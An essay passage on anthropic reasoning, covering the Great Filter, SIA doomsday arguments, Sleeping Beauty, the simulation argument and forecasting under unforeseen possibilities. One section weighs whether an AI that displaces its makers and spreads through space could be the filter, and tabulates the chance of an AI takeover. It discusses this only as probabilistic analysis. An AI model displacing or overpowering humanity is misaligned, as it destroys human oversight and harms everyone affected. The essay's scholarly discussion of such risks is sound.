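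### The Great Filter

Life on Earth has survived for billions of years, but no life from elsewhere seems to have reached us. Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, lists nine steps from a suitable star system to a "colonization explosion", in which a civilisation spreads through the visible universe. The steps in between include the first reproducing molecules, simple and complex cells, sex, multicellular animals, and tool-users with big brains. We are at the eighth step. None of the visible universe's stars, which number about a billion trillion, seems to have produced a colonization explosion. The Great Filter is Hanson's name for whatever makes the whole path so improbable.

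He expects civilisations that can spread to do so, because it takes only a few members who want to. Their descendants would use the stars and planets they reached, and over a million years the changes should become visible. But astronomers have been able to explain what they see with lifeless physical processes.

In *Where are they*, Bostrom writes that the filter may lie behind us, in some step that life on Earth was extraordinarily lucky to pass, or ahead of us. Suppose the chance that a star produces an expanding civilisation is 1 in 10^21. If 1 star in 10^20 produces a civilisation like ours, one in ten of those civilisations expands. If 1 star in 10^10 does, only one in 100 billion of them expands. Hanson therefore thinks evidence of alien life would probably be bad news, since it would suggest that the early steps were easy.

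The silence alone is only modest evidence for a filter ahead of us. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% credence to civilisations like ours being very rare, 10% to their being common but almost always failing to expand, and 30% to their being common and spreading visibly. The silence rules out the third possibility. The credence that they are common but fail to expand then rises from 10% to 14%, and the credence that they are very rare rises from 60% to 86%.

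The more likely it is that life is rare, the less the silence needs explaining. Sandberg and colleagues found in a 2018 paper that what scientists know is compatible with a high chance that we are alone. Mark Xu's *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* says the paper suggests that our uncertainty about how often life begins covers more than 200 orders of magnitude. With so much uncertainty, the average number of civilisations can be misleading. If there is a 50% chance that the galaxy has a million civilisations and a 50% chance that it has none besides ours, the average is half a million, but an empty sky should not be surprising.

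Other explanations for the silence don't require civilisations to be rare or to meet with disaster. *On Bayesian inference considerations and other issues concerning Drake's equation of Astrosociobiology* (2025) mentions one from the science fiction novel *Dark Forest*, in which civilisations stay quiet so that stronger ones won't find and destroy them. Hanson replies that such explanations have to hold for nearly everyone, because a few groups that preferred to colonise would end the silence.

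### Grace's argument

SIA treats our existence as evidence for hypotheses with more observers, which makes the modest case for a filter ahead of us overwhelming. Katja Grace argued this in *SIA doomsday* (2010) with a diagram of three possible worlds of three planets each. Hanson explains it in *Very Bad News*. The filter comes before life in the first world, before intelligence in the second, and before space colonisation in the third. One planet reaches our stage in each of the first two worlds, and all three do in the third. SIA therefore gives the third world a probability of 3/5.

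With more planets, the shift is larger. Suppose one planet in a thousand reaches our stage if the filter is early, and all of them do if it is late. SIA then favours the late filter by 1,000 to 1. The forecaster who gave a late filter 14% after seeing the silent sky now gives it 99.4%. Grace thinks that even someone who started with a one-in-a-billion chance that half the filter lies ahead would become fairly confident that a large part of it does.

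Part of SIA's appeal for Hanson was that it cancels the doomsday argument based on birth rank. Grace's argument gives a different reason to expect doom, and Hanson wrote that it had drastically increased his estimate of the risk to humanity.

The forum post *[Resolved] Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* objected that what we know about the Earth is enough to pick out one planet, so civilisations elsewhere can't affect the probability of our being here. The writer later withdrew the objection. Suppose there are four planets, and that only one has life if the filter is early but all four do if it is late. The chance that the Earth has life is then 1/4 with an early filter and 1 with a late one. Detailed knowledge of the Earth doesn't change that ratio.

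Stuart Armstrong's *SIA won't doom you* makes the better objection that the result depends on the prior over whole worlds. He compares two worlds with an early filter and two with a late one. In each pair, one world has twice as many civilisations at our stage as the other. SIA doubles the weight of the more populous world in both pairs, so if all four worlds start out equally probable, the odds of an early versus a late filter don't change. With another prior, SIA raises the probability of an early filter from 10% to 12%.

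Grace replied in the comments that these examples work only because the worlds with early filters are larger, which makes up for the planets the filter removes. For worlds of any given size, SIA still favours a late filter. She is right that the position of the filter gives us no reason to expect a larger world. Armstrong also described a world without a filter, in which life everywhere starts slowly and thousands of civilisations reach our stage at about the same time. SIA favours that world too, but it requires a remarkable coincidence of timing. Armstrong himself suspected that SIA would slightly increase the chance of doom.

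In *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, a post about her thesis, Grace argues that the rival rules mostly lead to the same conclusion. Neal's method agrees with SIA. Under SSA, the answer depends on the reference class. If the class contains only people at our stage, everyone in it shares our position wherever the filter lies, so the probability of a late filter stays at 14%. Suppose instead that the class includes future people, and that the one civilisation in the early-filter world eventually has a thousand times as many members as it has had so far. Then only about one person in a thousand in that world lives at our stage, while everyone does in the late-filter world. This again multiplies the odds of a late filter by about 1,000, this time through the doomsday argument. The method of Brewer and colleagues does not favour universes with more observers, so it can produce this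 second shift but not the first.

### Whether AI could be the filter

An AI that displaced its makers and then spread through space would explain the silent sky poorly, because it would be as visible as they would have been. Grace made this point in 2010, and Shulman agrees. The AI might be even more visible, since Hanson expects small machine intelligences to make the fastest colonists. Lists of possible filters still often include AI. The paper on Drake's equation, for instance, names the widespread use of AI and robotics among the threats that people have called the Great Filter.

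If 1,000 civilisations had reached our stage within sight of us and each had a 50% chance of producing such an AI, the chance that none did would be about 1 in 10^301. For the silence to have at least a 5% chance, each one's chance of producing such an AI would have to be about 0.3% or less. AI could still be the filter if it destroyed its makers and then broke down, or if people used it to build a weapon that killed everyone and left nothing behind.

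An expanding AI might exist without our having seen it. If it travelled at nearly the speed of light, it would arrive soon after the first sign of it, and afterwards nobody would be here to look. The physicist Max Tegmark and Bostrom addressed this kind of selection effect in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), which includes a "hostile space-colonizing robot race" in its list of catastrophes. If cosmic catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a catastrophe could stop them from forming. Since the Earth formed about 9 billion years after the Big Bang, they inferred with 95% confidence that such events strike a given place less than once every 2.5 billion years on average.

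Thomas treats survival as ordinary evidence and gets 4.5 billion years. Even the shorter figure implies a risk of only about 1 in 25 million per century. Both calculations assume a constant rate, which fits a physical process better than alien machines, because no civilisation could have existed in the very early universe.

None of this limits the danger from our own AI if the filter is behind us. If no other civilisation we could detect has reached our stage, none has had the chance to lose control of an AI, so the silence is no evidence about how often that happens. Suppose almost every civilisation in a late-filter world dies without leaving anything that spreads. If there is no late filter, the forecaster gives a 30% chance that AI displaces us and spreads, a 10% chance that we die out and a 60% chance that our descendants spread. The table combines these chances with the forecaster's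 10% credence in a late filter, which the silence raises to 14% and SIA then raises to 99.4%.

| Our future | Before considering the sky | Silent sky, without SIA | Silent sky, with SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI displaces us and spreads | 27% | 26% | 0.2% |
| We die out and nothing spreads | 19% | 23% | 99.5% |
| Our descendants spread | 54% | 51% | 0.4% |

The silence hardly changes the estimated risk of an AI takeover unless we accept SIA, in which case it implies that extinction is nearly certain and an AI takeover very improbable. A commenter on Grace's post concluded that accepting SIA makes AI less of a concern relative to other existential risks. The same calculation counts equally against a singularity that goes well, if the resulting civilisation would spread through space.

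### Simulated observers

The last column assumes that everyone who seems to be at our stage lives on a planet that has really reached it. Xu, whose essay is based on interviews with Shulman, rejects this assumption. A civilisation that had colonised galaxies could simulate its own past on computers, and the simulated people might have experiences just like ours. Xu supposes that, per galaxy, there would be a trillion times as many simulated observers in our position as there would be real ones if civilisations were common but always failed to expand. SIA would then favour expansion with simulations over Grace's scenario by a trillion to one.

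Doubts about simulations do little to reduce this. If the forecaster gives only a one in a million chance that anyone would both run them and make the people in them conscious, the factor of a trillion still leaves odds of a million to one. Someone who accepted a factor of 1,000 from SIA in Grace's argument has no obvious reason to reject the larger factor here.

SIA also implies confident answers to engineering questions. Xu quotes an example by Olson and Ord, in which you hear two equally convincing lectures. One implies that civilisations can expand at no more than a tenth of the speed of light, and the other implies nine tenths. Slower expansion lets about 1,000 times as many civilisations reach our stage before someone else arrives, so under SIA you should be 99.9% sure of the lower speed.

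Once simulations are included, SIA favours worlds in which expanding civilisations are common enough to use most of the available resources. This requires roughly one expanding civilisation in each region of space that a civilisation could reach, and more would add little. SIA then doesn't strongly favour worlds where most civilisations at our stage fail over worlds where most don't. A comment on *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, a forum post about civilisations that expand rapidly, reports the same result from a numerical model: SIA doesn't imply doom when simulations of people like us are included. Xu doesn't endorse SIA and claims only that people who do should conclude that they are probably in a simulation, not that the filter is ahead.

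## Copies, simulations and infinite populations

Simulated people could have exactly the same evidence as one another, or as us. Most of the arguments so far leave this possibility out. Stuart Armstrong, one of the critics of Grace's filter argument, holds that as long as no two observers share the same evidence, anthropic problems need only ordinary updating by Bayes' theorem, which then agrees with the self-indication assumption (SIA).

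Armstrong illustrates this with a walk through a wood. Suppose there is a 50% chance that somebody has tampered with one of two roads, and that each road is an equally likely target. You take road A and arrive safely. The chance that somebody tampered with road B then rises from 25% to 33%. Nobody would question this figure if the tampering were a roadblock or a coat of pink paint, and Armstrong argues that a deadly trap gives the same figure. Suppose anyone on the trapped road would see the trap shortly before it went off. You would be alive at that moment on either road, so ordinary updating applies, and nothing you learn afterwards changes the result. Anyone who disagreed would need to know how much warning the trap gave before they could say how probable the trap was.

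This result doesn't determine which prior to use. Suppose you think it equally likely that all of a trillion planets have life or that only one does. Being born on a particular planet then favours life everywhere by a trillion to one. If you instead give each planet an independent 50% chance of life, being born on yours raises the expected number of inhabited planets by only one half.

People meet Armstrong's condition because no two have the same memories, but digital minds may not. A developer could save a digital mind, run it, then restore the saved version and run it again, or start a thousand copies with identical memories and inputs. If a singularity produced such minds, these cases could become routine. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2011) points out that our ancestors never experienced duplication, so evolution can't have given us good intuitions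 about it.

### Sleeping Beauty

In *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000), the philosopher Adam Elga describes what has become the standard example. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. On heads, they wake her on Monday only. On tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows all this in advance. When she wakes and doesn't know what day it is, what probability should she assign to heads?

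The philosopher David Lewis answered 1/2. Beauty gave heads a probability of 1/2 on Sunday, and she knew then that she would wake up, so she learns nothing new when she wakes. The quick argument for 1/3 is that if the researchers ran the experiment 1,000 times, about 500 wakings would follow heads and 1,000 would follow tails.

Elga also gives an argument for 1/3 that doesn't depend on repetition. When Beauty wakes, it is either Monday after heads, Monday after tails, or Tuesday after tails. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to favour either day, so the two tails situations are equally probable. If she learned that it was Monday, she should give heads a probability of 1/2, because the researchers could just as well toss the coin on Monday night, and a fair coin that hasn't been tossed has an even chance of landing heads. The two Monday situations are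 therefore equally probable too, so all three are equally probable and heads has a probability of 1/3.

Someone who answers 1/2 gives the three situations probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. If Beauty then learns that it is Monday, her credence in heads rises to 2/3, even if the coin has not yet been tossed. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) gives 1/2 if the reference class is Beauty's wakings, and SIA gives 1/3. Armstrong describes the puzzle as a conflict between three intuitions: that heads has a probability of 1/2 on waking, that it still does once Beauty knows it is Monday, and that she should update in the standard way. At least one must be given up, and Elga gives up the first, Lewis the second and Joe Halpern, in one argument, the third.

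### Why updating does not settle it

In standard conditioning, you start with a list of ways the world could be, eliminate those that the evidence excludes, and scale up the probabilities of the rest. You can never restore a possibility you have eliminated. This suits facts about the world, such as how a coin landed, because they stay true. But on Sunday Beauty is certain that it is Sunday, so conditioning can't later lead her to believe that it is Monday or Tuesday.

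Elga represents Beauty's beliefs with "centred worlds", each of which specifies a person and a time as well as a state of the world. Tails is then one world with two possible centres. This describes her uncertainty, but she also needs a rule for dividing her credence among the centres.

Part of such a rule seems fairly natural. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (Elga, 2004), Dr. Evil learns that someone has made a duplicate of him, and Elga argues that he should consider himself just as likely to be the duplicate as the original. But this argument covers only copies within one world. It doesn't settle whether Beauty should give more weight to a world in which she wakes twice than to one in which she wakes once.

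Even supporters of 1/3 disagree about why it is right. Elga thought that Beauty receives no new information, and concluded that a perfectly rational person can change her mind without any. On Sunday she is certain that on Monday she will give heads a probability of 1/3, yet she is right to give it 1/2 until then. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) instead defends 1/3 by counting being awake as new information. It describes an outsider, Prince Probability, who meets Beauty while she is awake. If he comes on one of the two days at random, he has a 50% chance of finding her awake after heads and a 100% chance after tails, so he should give heads a probability of 1/3. He has the same role as the guards in Neal's example, and a supporter of 1/2 can again reply that the prince could have found Beauty asleep, but she could not have found herself asleep.

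*Revisiting the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2024) accepts 1/2 as the right credence for the experimenters and 1/3 for Beauty, who doesn't know which day it is.

Neal's method gives 1/3 for a human Beauty, but exact copying changes the result. Suppose each waking has an independent chance ε of including some particular detail, such as a fly on the ceiling. Beauty sees the fly and conditions on the fact that it appears at some waking. The chance of this is ε after heads and 2ε − ε² after tails, so:

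P(heads given that the detail occurs) = 1 / (3 − ε)

An ordinary morning contains so many details that the chance, ε, of exactly that combination is tiny, and Beauty's credence in heads is very close to 1/3. If Beauty is instead a program that the researchers run from the same saved state with the same inputs each time, every detail is certain to occur whichever way the coin lands, so ε is 1 and her credence is 1/2. The program's credence therefore depends on whether the second run would differ from the first in some way unrelated to the coin.

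### Choosing a policy instead of a credence

Betting seems a natural way to test which credence is right. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) examines decisions whose payoffs add up across wakings. If Beauty considers only what her present choice causes, using a credence of 1/3 always maximises her expected total payoff, but using 1/2 sometimes does not. But the paper also describes a more complex game, designed by another researcher, in which using 1/3 arguably leads to the wrong decision.

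In *against UD+ASSA, part 1*, an email to a discussion list, Wei Dai (2007) describes a case where the best guess is the outcome with the lower credence. A mad scientist has uploaded your mind to a computer. He rolls a ten-sided die, and if it lands on 0 he makes 90 copies of you. All of you must then guess whether it landed on 0, and you will all guess alike. If you are right, he will support your family. Weighting each outcome by the number of copies gives a probability of 91% that the die landed on 0. Dai would still guess that it did not, because his family then gets the support in nine cases out of ten.

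Finney replied that if the copies went on to have different experiences, the thought that you were in the larger group would be compelling, yet you should still guess the other way. He took this as a sign that the thought experiment was flawed, and Dai as a sign that we can do without the probability, since we end up ignoring it. Another member of the list pointed out that the best guess would change if the prize went to you instead of your family.

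Armstrong turned this approach into a theory. Suppose that at every waking Beauty can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. On Sunday she can work out the highest price x at which she would want her future selves to buy it. If she will give all the money to a cause, purchases after tails count twice, and her expected profit is:

1/2 × 2(1 − x) + 1/2 × (−x) = 1 − 3x/2

She should buy at any price below 67p, as if tails had a probability of 2/3. If she instead cares about the average profit per waking, the calculation becomes:

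1/2 × (1 − x) + 1/2 × (−x) = 1/2 − x

She should now pay no more than 50p. Both calculations use only the ordinary 50% chance of tails. The table gives Armstrong's results for five sets of values, treating the two wakings as two selves.

| What Beauty cares about | Highest price | Resembles |
|---|---|---|
| A cause, such as a charity | 67p | SIA |
| The total welfare of her selves | 67p | SIA |
| The average welfare of her selves | 50p | SSA |
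| Only herself, identified by physical continuity | 67p | SIA |
| Only herself, identified by psychological continuity | 50p | SSA |

The reference class problem reappears as a question about whose welfare Beauty values. If she cares about average welfare and includes ten other people in the average, the most she will pay rises from 50p to 65p. As she includes more people, it approaches 67p, just as adding outsiders to a reference class brings SSA's answers closer to those of SIA.

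We also cannot work out Beauty's credence from what she pays. She will pay up to 67p if she gives tails a probability of 2/3 and considers only her own purchase, or if she gives tails 1/2 but reasons that her other self will buy whenever she does. If she gives tails 2/3 and also counts her other self's purchase, she will pay up to 80p. At that price she loses 80p after heads and gains 40p in all after tails, an average loss of 20p per experiment.

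Armstrong extends the theory to agents who are not identical by using what he calls a linking, a restriction on the decisions that two agents could jointly reach. A linking is self-confirming if the agents make it true by believing it. For identical copies, deciding alike is a self-confirming linking, but deciding differently is not, because they would decide alike even if they believed otherwise. An agent who follows anthropic decision theory accepts a self-confirming linking with anyone who would do the same, and then maximises expected utility using ordinary probabilities.

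The theory makes the presumptuous philosopher less strange. If he cares only about himself, he bets at even odds on the two cosmological theories. If he cares about the total winnings of all his copies, he bets at enormous odds on the more populous universe, but only because so many copies of him would win there.

In Armstrong's version of the doomsday argument, people choose between two coupons. One pays £1 if humanity survives, and the other pays £1 if an unrelated event of the same probability occurs. Suppose this probability is 50%, and there will be 200 trillion people if humanity survives and 200 billion if it does not. Someone who wants to raise average welfare values the second coupon about 500 times as highly as the first, because it can pay out even if humanity does not survive, and £1 raises the average far more when there are fewer people. This person acts as if they feared extinction,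 even though they consider the two events equally probable.

Armstrong concludes that the doomsday argument gives us no reason to fear extinction beyond what ordinary evidence gives. That is true if we only need to make a decision, but someone who wants to know whether humanity will survive a singularity still has no rule for taking their own position into account. Two forecasters with the same evidence but different values may also bet differently on survival, so their bets don't show what either believes.

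### The simulation argument

Bostrom's simulation argument, which he published in 2003, raises the question of which observer we are in our own case. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, summarises its conclusion, which is that at least one of three propositions is true:

1. Humanity will very probably go extinct before it reaches a "posthuman" stage, with abilities far beyond ours.
2. Any posthuman civilisation is extremely unlikely to run many simulations of its own history.
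3. We almost certainly live in a computer simulation.

Suppose that 1% of civilisations like ours become posthuman, that 1% of those simulate their history, and that each of these runs a million simulations with as many conscious people as the real history. There are then 100 simulated histories for every real one, and 99% of people with experiences like ours live in simulations. At least one of the first two percentages has to be extremely small to avoid a result of this kind.

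The last step goes from the proportion of people who are simulated to our own credence that we are. Bostrom compares it to learning that 60% of people carry a stretch of DNA with no noticeable effects. If you know nothing else about whether you have it, your credence that you do should be 60%. Likewise, if 99% of people like us live in simulations, our credence that we do should be 99%. Someone with a 70% credence that at least one of the first two propositions is true must therefore have a credence of roughly 30% or more that they live in a simulation.

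A forecast of a successful singularity makes the first proposition less probable. Bostrom expects superintelligent AI to reduce the computing power that simulations need by filling in details only where somebody looks. He also says that the third proposition would become more probable if our civilisation came close to technological maturity without seeing any clear danger ahead.

The simulation argument can undermine its own evidence. The forecast that people will run vast numbers of simulations rests on what we have observed about computers and the laws of physics. If we live in a simulation, those observations may be evidence only about the simulation. Bostrom also mentions that simulators might stop a civilisation that was about to use too much computing power, and we would expect a singularity to use that much.

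Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a singularity at 80% if we are not in a simulation, and then concludes from the simulation argument that there is a 50% chance that we are in one. The overall probability of a singularity in our world is then 40% if simulators always prevent singularities and 90% if they always cause them. The forecaster has no data on what simulators do, so Bayes' theorem can't narrow this range.

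Bostrom replies that this circularity does not defeat the argument. If we are not in a simulation, our evidence is sound, and it shows that at least one of the three propositions is true. If we are in a simulation, the third proposition is true.

Birch (2012), in *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*, finds the simulation argument unconvincing. The argument requires good evidence about the physical limits of computing, since without it we have no reason to expect so many simulations. It also requires that we have no evidence about whether we have real, physical hands. If we had such evidence, we should use it to judge whether we are simulated, instead of relying on the proportion of observers who are. Yet we seem to know about our hands at least as well as we know about the limits of computers.

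Birch states the third proposition as a claim about numbers, that nearly all observers with experiences like ours live in simulations. This could be false even if we live in one, because the simulators' physics might be so restrictive that they need a computer the size of a galaxy to simulate a single person. The argument therefore shows only that either we live in a simulation or one of the three propositions is true, and Birch argues that this sets no minimum for our credence that we live in a simulation. In his modified DNA example, you read that 60% of people carry the sequence, but you also know that only people without it reliably receive the true figure. If you carry it, the figure may be wrong, so you have no reason to adopt 60% as your credence that you do.

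Simulated people could not infer the minimum power of the simulators' machines from the computers that seem to exist in their world. Running a simulated computer requires a real one at least as powerful, but the simulators could instead give one observer the experience of reading about powerful computers, which takes far less computing power.

Birch allows one exception, based on the Dr. Evil case. If you knew that the world contained both you and a simulated duplicate with exactly your experiences, you could doubt which of the two you were without doubting physics, since both would have the same evidence about the same world. But simulations of history would seldom contain exact duplicates. If you knew, for example, that bananas looked a different colour to the duplicate, then doubting which of the two you were would also leave you unsure what colour bananas really were.

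Birch's objection leaves open whether we live in a simulation and whether anyone will ever run one, but it shows that a forecaster can't use present evidence to predict a huge number of simulations and then treat that evidence as neutral about being in one. Xu's argument that SIA favours simulations has a similar weakness, because the factor of a trillion comes from estimates of how many simulations would be possible. A forecaster can still give simulated worlds a high prior, but then the conclusion comes from that prior rather than from evidence about AI.

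### Infinite populations

Bostrom originally left out the possibility that the world is infinite. If the world contains infinitely many simulated people and infinitely many others, the proportion who are simulated is undefined.

Infinite worlds cause trouble for SIA as well. Suppose you are nearly certain that there are a trillion observers and give a larger world a one in a billion chance. If the larger world has 10^21 observers, SIA makes the two about equally probable. If it has 10^30, SIA favours it by a billion to one. As the number of observers in the larger world grows without limit, its probability approaches 1, however small its nonzero prior. SIA therefore makes us certain that the world is infinite before we have any evidence. It also gives no way to compare two infinite worlds, since both have infinite weight.

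Armstrong notes that SIA fails if the expected number of observers is infinite, even when every possible world is finite. Suppose there is a 1/2 chance of two observers, a 1/4 chance of four, a 1/8 chance of eight, and so on. Each world has a weight of 1 under SIA, so the total is infinite and the weights cannot be scaled into probabilities that add up to 1.

SSA needs the proportion of observers who share your evidence, and in an infinite world this depends on the order in which you count them. *Eternal inflation and its implications* demonstrates the problem with whole numbers. Let odd numbers stand for biological people and even numbers for simulated ones:

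- 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, ... gives one half biological.
- 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6, ... gives two thirds biological.

Both lists contain every number exactly once. The first is in the usual order, but observers have no built-in numbering that would give them a usual order. Cosmologists can't count observers in order of time either. In the theory of eternal inflation, space keeps expanding extremely fast for ever, while "pocket universes" form within it where the fast expansion has ended. These pockets are so far apart that different observers will disagree about which of two formed first.

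In a large enough universe, every possible observation occurs somewhere. Somebody will read a report that AI research has doubled in speed, whether or not such reports usually come before an intelligence explosion. That somebody reads it is therefore certain on every hypothesis and can't change the odds. Neal notes that ordinary experimental errors are enough to cause this problem, since some scientists in a vast universe will get any given wrong result. Bostrom's solution is SSA, which implies that our observations are probably accurate because most observations are. But in an infinite universe, "most" is undefined until someone chooses a way to count observations.

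Boltzmann brains make the choice urgent. These are observers that form out of random fluctuations in heat or empty space. There is a minuscule probability that a fluctuation could produce a working brain with false memories of a life on Earth, but in a universe that lasts for ever, this may happen infinitely often. If we count in a way that makes such brains far more common than people who evolved, we should conclude that we are probably Boltzmann brains. But then our memories of learning physics are false, and we have no reason to believe the theory that led us to this conclusion. The simulation argument threatens our evidence in much the same way.

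*Cosmological Ontology and Epistemology* (2014) defines the measure problem as how to obtain the probabilities of observations from the quantum state of the universe. A measure assigns weights to observations so that their proportions are well defined even when there are infinitely many. Cosmologists have proposed several measures, and each has drawbacks.

Bostrom suggests choosing a point in space and time, finding the proportion of each kind of observation within a sphere around it, and letting the sphere grow without limit. If we may be in a simulation, he starts from the computer that ultimately runs it. This works well if the universe is much the same everywhere. If the proportion never settles as the sphere grows, or the value it settles at depends on the starting point, we still have to choose an order in which to count the observations.

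Other measures count everything that happens before a certain time and then move that time later and later. *Predictions in eternal inflation* says their main defect is that their results depend on how one defines time, and relativity doesn't single out one definition. Some definitions also lead to the "youngness paradox". If the number of pocket universes doubles in every period, half of those counted will always have formed in the latest period. In eternal inflation the growth can be so fast that universes one second younger than ours far outnumber those of our age. *Life at the Interface of Particle Physics and String Theory* (2013) calls such predictions disastrous and concludes that one can't trust anything else predicted by a method that makes them.

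A third approach counts only what lies along a single path through space and time. This avoids having to define time for the whole universe, but the answers usually depend on where the path begins, which nobody knows. Two of the most popular measures are one that counts by how far space has expanded and one that counts what lies within causal reach of a single path. *Dynamical systems of eternal inflation* (2012) reports that even these two measures lead to logical inconsistencies when applied to laboratory experiments.

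*Is there any coherent measure for eternal inflation?* (2012) sets out two axioms that connect a measure with the ordinary idea of probability and shows that no measure can satisfy both in a simple model of an infinite universe. Some measures satisfy them in certain more realistic models, but these measures are unacceptable for other reasons and fail if pocket universes can collide. *How unitary cosmology generalizes thermodynamics and solves the inflationary entropy problem* (2011) concludes that inflation, strictly speaking, makes no testable predictions until someone solves the measure problem.

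Neal's method avoids measures altogether, but only by leaving out universes large enough to contain exact duplicates. Armstrong's decision theory also avoids them, and it still works with infinitely many observers if there is a limit to how good or bad an outcome can be, or if there are only finitely many options. However, it gives a policy rather than a probability.

The choice of measure would also change what we can infer about a singularity from our own position. With a measure that leads to the youngness paradox, civilisations at our stage vastly outnumber those a century further on, even if every civilisation survives its singularity and fills a galaxy. Finding ourselves before a singularity would then be no evidence that civilisations rarely survive one. With a measure that counts every period of a civilisation's history equally, the same fact could be strong evidence under SSA that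 they rarely do.

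## Unconsidered possibilities and ignorance that one number cannot express

A measure, like a prior, can assign weights only to possibilities that somebody has described, and Bayes' theorem can only redistribute probability among them. If a forecaster lists a stall in AI research, steady progress and an intelligence explosion, the three probabilities add up to 100% both before and after any new evidence. If the forecaster later thinks of a fourth possibility, conditioning on evidence would always leave it at zero, so the forecaster has to set its probability some other way.

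Most forecasts risk leaving out possibilities, but a forecast of what follows a singularity in Vinge's sense is incomplete by definition. If our models stop working at that point, nobody can list in advance what could happen afterwards. Vinge thought science fiction writers had noticed this first, when they met "an opaque wall across the future" much closer than they expected. Forecasting whether people will survive the singularity is harder than forecasting when it will happen, which needs only a list of dates. "They survive" and "they don't" cover every case, but each includes futures that nobody can describe, so we can't work out how probable today's evidence would be if either were true.

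The blogger Violet Hour, in *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset*, compares two people at a poker table. One knows the rules and the deck, and should calculate the probability of an opponent's hand. The other has never heard of card games, and should ask what is going on before calculating anything. Violet Hour suspects that many disputes about when AGI will arrive are between people with different pictures of how the world works, though they look like disputes about numbers.

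### The catch-all hypothesis

The usual repair is to add a catch-all hypothesis, which is that something not on the list is true. This makes the list complete by definition. Suppose a forecaster gives the catch-all a prior of 2% and divides the other 98% among the stated hypotheses. Then something happens that had a probability of only 0.001 on every stated hypothesis. With L for its probability on the catch-all, the posterior is:

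P(catch-all given the evidence) = 0.02 × L / (0.02 × L + 0.98 × 0.001)

| Probability of the evidence on the catch-all (L) | Posterior of the catch-all |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.2% |
| 0.001 | 2% |
| 0.01 | 17% |
| 0.05 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 91% |

Nothing determines L, the probability of the evidence if the catch-all hypothesis is true. We can estimate how probable a doubling of research speed would be if an intelligence explosion had begun, because that hypothesis has some content. But the catch-all is a mixture, in unknown proportions, of hypotheses that nobody has thought of. A surprising event may not support it, because the unlisted hypotheses may make that event just as improbable as the listed ones do.

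The prior of 2% is easier to defend. According to Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin base it on how often a person has overlooked possibilities in the past, but that doesn't help with L.

Comparisons between the stated hypotheses don't depend on L. If the evidence is three times as probable given an explosion as given steady progress, the odds of an explosion against steady progress triple, whatever the probability of the catch-all. The forecaster can therefore say that an explosion has become more probable relative to steady progress, but not how probable either is, and both may have become less probable overall.

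The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson doubt in *Beyond Uncertainty* that a catch-all covering "everything else" even makes sense. To understand "everything else", a person would need some grasp of all the possibilities, so that they could subtract the ones on their list, and they lack that grasp. Steele and Stefánsson accept a more modest "subjective catch-all", a broad class of contingencies that someone suspects they have left out. It resembles the vague propositions that people use every day, such as "some unusual road incident occurs".

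Steele and Stefánsson's main example is a plan to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. A policymaker might prefer to go ahead in every case she can describe, and still refuse because of the cases she can't. Suppose she gives 95% to the cases she can describe, in which the plan gains 10 on average, and 5% to a "subjective catch-all" that covers the rest. She will refuse if she expects the plan to lose more than 190 in the catch-all, because 5% of 190 equals 95% of 10. Steele and Stefánsson use this kind of reasoning to infer her expectations about the unknown from her choices. The inference describes her attitude but gives her no reason to hold it, and someone deciding whether to build a superintelligent machine would have the same difficulty.

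### When somebody thinks of a new possibility

In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for adding a possibility to the list. They called it reverse Bayesianism. It requires the old possibilities to keep their probabilities in the same proportions:

P(A) / P(B) before the discovery = P(A) / P(B) after it

Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to an intelligence explosion, 60% to steady progress and 20% to a technical stall, and then thinks of a worldwide ban on AI research. If the ban gets 25%, the others fall to 15%, 45% and 15%. If it gets 50%, they fall to 10%, 30% and 10%. Reverse Bayesianism allows both because the original three possibilities keep the same proportions. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) point out in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* that the rule doesn't fully determine the new probabilities, so they add an assumption to narrow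 them down.

Steele and Stefánsson argue that even the proportions can reasonably change. In one example, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late. You conclude that they are having an affair rather than just being warm friends. Someone then suggests that they are planning a surprise party for your birthday, which hadn't occurred to you. An affair now seems less probable relative to warm friendship than it did before, although the rule requires the ratio to stay the same.

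The same can happen with evidence about AI. Suppose a forecaster considers it equally probable that an explosion has begun and that it hasn't. Then an AI system's test scores jump, which had a 60% chance if an explosion had begun and a 20% chance if it hadn't, so the probability of an explosion rises to 75%. Later the forecaster realises that the test questions may have leaked into the system's training data. If there was a 50% chance of a leak either way, and a leak was certain to raise the scores, the two likelihoods should have been 80% and 60%. The odds of an explosion then fall from 3:1 to 4:3, a probability of 57%, whereas reverse Bayesianism would have kept them at 3:1.

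One could defend the rule by dividing the change into two steps. The new possibility first joins the list without changing the old ratios, and the forecaster then learns something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson find the second step artificial because nothing happens between the steps that the forecaster could learn from. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, divides the change differently. He argues that we need a theory of how the set of possibilities changes before we can state a rule for extending credences to the new ones.

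A later version of the rule allows a discovery to rule out some of the old possibilities altogether (Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø, 2020). Schipper (2025) considers a person who has several possible priors and uses the one they trust most. If they have even slight doubts about it, a new possibility can lead them to switch to another prior, and the ratios between the old probabilities may then change. This seems the most realistic account of how a singularity in Vinge's sense would affect a forecast.

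Steele and Stefánsson conclude that there is no general rule for which credences to hold fixed. Reverse Bayesianism works when the new possibility is irrelevant to the comparison between the old ones. But a forecaster has to think of the possibility before judging whether it is relevant.

### How one prior turns ignorance into knowledge

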